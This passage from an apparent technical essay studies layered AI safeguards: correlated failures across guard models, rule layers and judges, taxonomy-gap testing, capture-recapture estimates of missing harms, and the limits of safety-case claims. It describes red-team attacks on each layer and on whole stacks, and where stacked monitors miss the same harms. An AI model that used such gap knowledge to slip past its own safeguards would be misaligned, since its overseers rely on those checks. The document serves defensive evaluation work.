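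Several specifications are also harder to audit than one, because an auditor has to read more rules and work out how they interact, and every update may create a new conflict. Popov and colleagues point to a related problem in software, where regulators often require both programs to pass before a company can use the system. A second program improves safety but also gives the project another way to fail approval. It helps to keep the second specification short and to record each rule's source, purpose and owner. Even with these measures, a company that can't keep one policy up to date will probably do worse with three.

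The most serious objection is that lists written by separate teams may share a source. Both teams may have read the same published taxonomy or asked a language model for a first draft. Using models from two different companies may not solve the problem, because there is evidence that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. The 17 lists that Egal and Taskin examined show that a gap can be very widespread, though the teams that wrote them may have left out the same harm because they had similar aims, not because they copied each other.

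A developer can reduce this risk by controlling what each team reads. For example, one team could work only from complaints and interviews, and finish its draft before seeing any existing taxonomy or using a language model. If the developer records where each category came from, it can check later whether two lists are separate, and it should count them as one if they have the same source. Changing the kind of specification gives better protection than changing who writes it, because a limit on refunds or a search for unusual clusters doesn't depend on anyone having named the harm.

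Finally, the effort might be better spent on improving one specification. Popov and colleagues mention the same choice in software, between checking a single program much more thoroughly and developing several versions, and say there are too few data to settle it. Their mathematics also supports concentrating on one method when it is known to be much better. If the developer in the earlier example knew that method A was ten times better than the other, two programs from A would have a worst-case risk of 0.25%, compared with 2.5% for one program from each method.

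This last objection holds when the developer knows what is missing and the existing layers have the information to detect it. If complaints show that a taxonomy omits the tracking of private people, adding that category to every layer takes less work than maintaining a second taxonomy, and it helps the whole stack. The objection also holds when the stack has only one or two layers and gaps are rare, since by the break-even calculation, accuracy on the harms already listed then matters more. It holds, too, when the developer only has the resources for a second specification that rewrites the first.

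It is the worse choice when the missing harm depends on information the existing layers don't receive. A guard that reads only the conversation could not detect that the man had moved out, however well the energy supplier's taxonomy was worded.

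## Testing a stack for shared gaps

A developer can look for shared weaknesses by checking whether the layers fail together. This shows how much each layer adds against the harms on a test list, but it can't reveal harms the list leaves out. The developer has to test the specification as well to find those.

### Three kinds of joint failure

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, tests seven safeguards around one model, using 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. It distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse.

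| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Whether the same harmful behaviours get past each layer | Attack each layer separately, with prompts written for that layer, and compare the behaviours that get through |
| Whether layers fail on the same input | Send identical prompts to every layer and compare the prompts that get through |
| What gets past the assembled stack | Attack all the layers at once |

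A stack can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, two layers might each let through instructions for forging a prescription in response to some prompts, but block the prompts that the other layer misses.

For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. As a baseline, they attacked the model three times with no safeguard in place. The average correlation between pairs of these runs was 0.620, because the attack tended to succeed on the same behaviours each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish any pair of safeguards from this baseline. Five of the 21 pairs had a higher correlation, but by 0.026 at most, and the three baseline correlations differed from each other by up to 0.094.

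One of the seven safeguards was a guard model that blocked nearly everything, so its few failures had little correlation with the others'. Among the fifteen pairs of other safeguards, the average correlation between failures was 0.585. This fell to 0.171 when Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how easily the unprotected model produced each behaviour. That factor therefore explained 71% of the correlation. On a second model, which refused far more requests by itself, it explained 34%.

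These figures don't rule out a shared definition of harm as a cause. An unprotected model may produce a behaviour easily because its refusal training didn't cover it, and the other layers may not cover it either. "Difficulty" would then partly reflect a specification gap.

The second quantity can also mislead. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 prompts to every safeguard, two safeguards blocked none of them and correlated perfectly with each other. But both also correlated perfectly with the unprotected model. Without that comparison, a tester might have concluded that the two shared a weakness, when neither did anything against those prompts.

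For the third quantity, separate tests gave overly optimistic results. Based on those tests, the six safeguards other than the guard model should have let through 47% of the behaviours, but together they let through 57%. The full stack of seven refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that each safeguard had let through on its own. Some safeguards change the prompt or how the model answers, which affects what the others receive.

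Both models are open and date from 2023. The results also depended on the attack method, with the guard model letting through 3% of the behaviours under one method and 19% under another. The fixed list of 100 behaviours is a bigger limitation for finding specification gaps, because a harm missing from the list can't affect any of the three quantities.

### What a second layer is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failure among five layers that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. One layer consisted of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

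Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% would have been missed by both, but 5.2% were. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% were missed by both it and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the stack's average miss rate:

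equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

With the geometric mean as the average, the formula gives about 1.3 layers for the two judges. When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four together 1.65, and the rule layer with one judge 1.9 to 2.1.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that got past any group of three judges.

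This result supports mixing rules with judges, but it doesn't show why the mixture worked, because the rules differed from the judges in both specification and implementation. Three of the four judges received the same instructions, while the rule layer had its own patterns.

### Match two taxonomies against each other

The least expensive way to test a specification is to compare the stack's taxonomy with one written by people who haven't seen it, which doesn't require running a model. Two people, working separately, try to match each category in either taxonomy to a category in the other. The developer then lists any category without a match as a possible gap.

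Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, describe a comparison of this kind for the British Ministry of Defence. Two companies competing for an equipment contract had each listed the hazards of the same proposed system, and independent safety auditors compared the lists. The auditors sorted their comparisons into four classes:

1. The two descriptions have equivalent wording and meaning.
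2. The wording differs, but the intent is clearly the same.
3. One entry corresponds to several, or several to several.
4. The entry has no match.

The unmatched entries included some ordinary dangers, such as excessive vibration, which only one company had listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other had listed. The Ministry later told the winning company about some of its possible omissions.

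The third class caused the auditors the most difficulty. One company had a single entry for "human error", while the other had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. A broad entry in a harm taxonomy, such as "privacy", can hide a gap in the same way. Whoever matches the entries should therefore read the full definitions and treat a one-to-many match as unresolved until someone has tested it.

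For each unmatched or unresolved category, the developer then writes a few harmful requests and runs them through the stack. Some categories will turn out to fall under another heading, and others will describe content the developer permits on purpose. The developer should record each decision to permit content and the reason for it, so a later reader can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

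### Use a test set from a taxonomy that no layer used

The next test measures how the stack handles another author's definition of harm. The developer picks a taxonomy that was not used in any layer's policy, training data or earlier tests. Confirming this may require tracing the datasets used to build each purchased guard. For each category, people who know the subject write harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and label them using the taxonomy's definitions.

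Every layer then checks every case, even after another layer has blocked it. A production stack usually stops at the first block, so its records don't show whether later layers would have caught the request. The developer should then also run the cases through the assembled stack, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards affect each other.

One of Yang's three collections of actions had a similar purpose. It covered areas the standard rules did not target, such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains. The rule layer missed 53% of the harmful actions in it, compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections. The judges caught most of what the rules missed, so the gap was largely confined to the rule layer. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, the rules and any one judge together missed between one and three of the 87 harmful actions.

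Some of the misses will be requests the developer allows on purpose, such as insults to a politician. The developer should report those cases separately rather than delete them, since readers may disagree about whether they should be allowed.

### Withhold a category from every layer

A developer can also create a gap on purpose and see what gets through. The earlier experiment with withheld topics removed them from one guard's training data. To test a stack, the developer has to remove the category from all the layers:

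1. Choose a category and set aside harmful test cases, with harmless cases that resemble them.
2. Delete its rule from every policy and its examples from every training set, including near-copies filed under other headings.
3. Retrain the layers, reset their thresholds and run the test cases.
4. Compare the joint miss rate with that of the complete stack.
5. Repeat with several categories, including some that have little in common with the rest of the taxonomy.

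Suppose each of three layers misses 40% of the withheld harm. If their misses were independent, 6.4% would get past all three. If the developer finds that 25% gets past, the three layers are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent layers by Yang's formula, and another layer of the same kind would probably add little protection against forgotten harms.

The developer should repeat the test with the examples left in the training data but labelled safe, as labellers would mark them if the taxonomy omitted the harm.

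The result is still likely to be too optimistic, because the developer can't remove what the underlying language models have already learned about familiar harms. Software engineers had a similar problem when they planted artificial defects in programs to estimate how many real ones testers were missing. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones.

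Cost is another obstacle, especially for the main model's refusal training. A developer who can't afford to retrain the main model could withhold the category only from the classifiers and monitoring, and say so in the report. This narrower test shows whether those layers share the gap, but not what the whole stack would miss.

### Report covered and uncovered harm separately

The outside test set contains harms that the stack's shared specification covers and harms that it doesn't, so a single score for the whole set can lead to the wrong remedy. Before seeing any results, two people should read the specification and mark each harmful case as covered or uncovered. Cases on which they disagree form a third group, because the disagreement suggests that the definition is ambiguous.

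The table gives invented results for three layers with equal miss rates, leaving out the ambiguous cases.

| | Covered harm | Uncovered harm | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by each layer | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Joint misses expected if the layers were independent | 0.1 | 51 | 2 |
| Actual joint misses | 2 | 60 | 62 |

The stack needs a different specification, because 60 of the 62 joint misses are uncovered harm, and most of those would occur even if the layers were independent. A developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that the layers fail together about thirty times as often as they should, and might replace one with another vendor's model. That would have been the better choice if most of the joint misses had been disguised requests for listed harms.

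The overall figure of 6.2% also depends on how many uncovered cases the test includes. Reporting the two rates separately lets a reader apply the earlier formula to any mixture of covered and uncovered requests. If only 2% of harmful requests in practice were uncovered, this stack would miss about 1.4% of all harmful requests.

A developer also needs enough cases in each group. None of the 129 harmful actions in one of Yang's collections got past both the rule layer and a judge, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true joint miss rate of up to about 2.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 cases without a joint miss.

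### Estimating how many categories both lists miss

Comparing two taxonomies reveals the categories that only one of them includes. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many categories both lack. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, they infer that the first catch contained about half of the population.

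With two lists of harms, the categories on the first list serve as the marked animals. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of categories they share, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team lists 40 categories of harm and another lists 30, and they share 24. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all categories, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four categories are on neither list.

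Software engineers have used this method when inspecting documents since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Caseley and his colleagues applied it to the defence companies' hazard lists. Halfway through the project, one company had 45 hazards in common use and the other had 33, with 22 on both lists. Together they had found 56 hazards, and the estimated total was about 68. By the end, the companies had 40 and 41, with 35 on both lists. They had then found 46 together, and the estimated total was 47.

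The final estimate suggests that the companies missed only one hazard, but it assumes that they worked independently. They started from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used checklists and the same method of hazard analysis. Caseley and colleagues count the common requirements and standard as reasons for confidence in the comparison, but sharing them also makes it more likely that both companies overlooked the same hazards.

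The formula underestimates the total when authors think alike. Suppose there are 50 harms that either team might think of and 30 more that neither would ever think of. The teams could still list 40 and 30 categories and share 24, so the formula would still give 50, although the true total is 80.

Tests on documents with known defects support this concern. Briand and colleagues used inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA and found that the estimates tended to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that capture-recapture gives underestimates, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. Briand and colleagues found none of the methods accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, so two taxonomies are too few for a reliable count.

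The formula can also overestimate the total. If a developer has one team work from the law and another from users' complaints, the lists may share only 10 categories. The formula then gives a total of 120, with 60 missing from both lists, but the overlap may be small only because the teams used different sources.

### How finely to draw the categories

Any estimate of missing categories also depends on how broadly the categories are defined. If the two teams grouped their entries under ten broad headings, such as privacy and fraud, both lists might include all ten. The formula would then estimate that nothing was missing, although the detailed lists suggested that four categories were. Rejecting two of the 24 matches as too loose would also change the result, raising the estimated total from 50 to about 55 and the number missing from four to six or seven.

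Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that a developer can treat a failure as new if the existing measures for earlier failures wouldn't deal with it. Fake investments and fake charities then count as one kind of failure if one protection stops both, while two kinds of stalking count separately if they need different protections.

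A count also gives a rare harm the same weight as a common one. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that one defect on a sign-in screen can affect more people than ten in an obscure menu. It estimates the chance that the next user will encounter an undiscovered defect by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports.

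The same approach works for a sample of conversations. If reviewers read 2,000 and find six kinds of harm exactly once each, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. This works because when many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true chance averaged 28%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. Li, Hays and colleagues instead calculate a bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence, even if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops testing as soon as it looks good enough.

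Both methods need a sample that resembles real use and reviewers who are free to report any kind of harm. If the reviewers used the stack's own taxonomy, the estimated chance of a new harm might fall to zero.

### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Much of the attention in a safety case should go to the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to failures in the earlier step of making sure the requirements covered all the hazards.

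Each test supports only a limited claim.

| Evidence | What a safety case may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test of each layer | The layer's miss rate on the tested harms | A miss rate for the stack |
| Same inputs for every layer | The joint miss rate on those cases, with an upper limit | Independence in general |
| Attack on the assembled stack | What these testers achieved with this method and effort | Resistance to other methods |
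| Comparison of two taxonomies | That the developer has considered every harm on either list | That the lists are complete |
| Test set from an outside taxonomy | The joint miss rate for harms that this taxonomy names | The miss rate for all uncovered harm |
| Withheld category | How the stack performs when its developers forget a harm of this kind | How it would handle a harm that nobody has described |
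| Capture–recapture | A rough estimate of how many harms both lists miss | A maximum number of missing harms |
| Sample of real conversations | A limit on the chance of a new harm that reviewers would recognise | A limit on harms they can't recognise |

Recent guidance treats the independence of safeguards as something to measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns developers not to assume that redundant safeguards are independent, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises them to calculate what their layers would achieve if independent, then correct the figure for any dependence. Such advice seems to have been slow to reach AI companies. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that none of the company or national safety frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth.

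A test that finds no correlation does not establish independence, because it may have been too small to detect one. Yang therefore set limits on dependence, then calculated how much dependence between the rule layer and each judge the data allowed. No pair met the main limit. All of them met a looser one, but so did two judges that clearly failed together, so Yang rejected the looser limit as useless. Yang concluded that the tests had detected no dependence but had not established independence. A safety case should use the same wording for a similar result, and should include a pair of layers known to fail together as a check on the test.

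Without good evidence about joint failure, a developer can still claim that the stack misses no more of a given set of cases than its best layer does, provided that any layer can block a request and the layers don't interfere with each other. If the best layer misses 5% of the cases, the developer can claim a miss rate of at most 5% for the stack, however many other layers it has. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to cite a measured joint miss rate. That measurement has to include cases of uncovered harm to support any claim about such harm.

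These claims also apply only to the versions that the developer tested. Yang asked a provider for one model and later found that a different version had answered 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the data field naming the model that had replied. A safety case should therefore name the version of every model and policy behind its figures, and the developer should repeat the tests when any of them changes.
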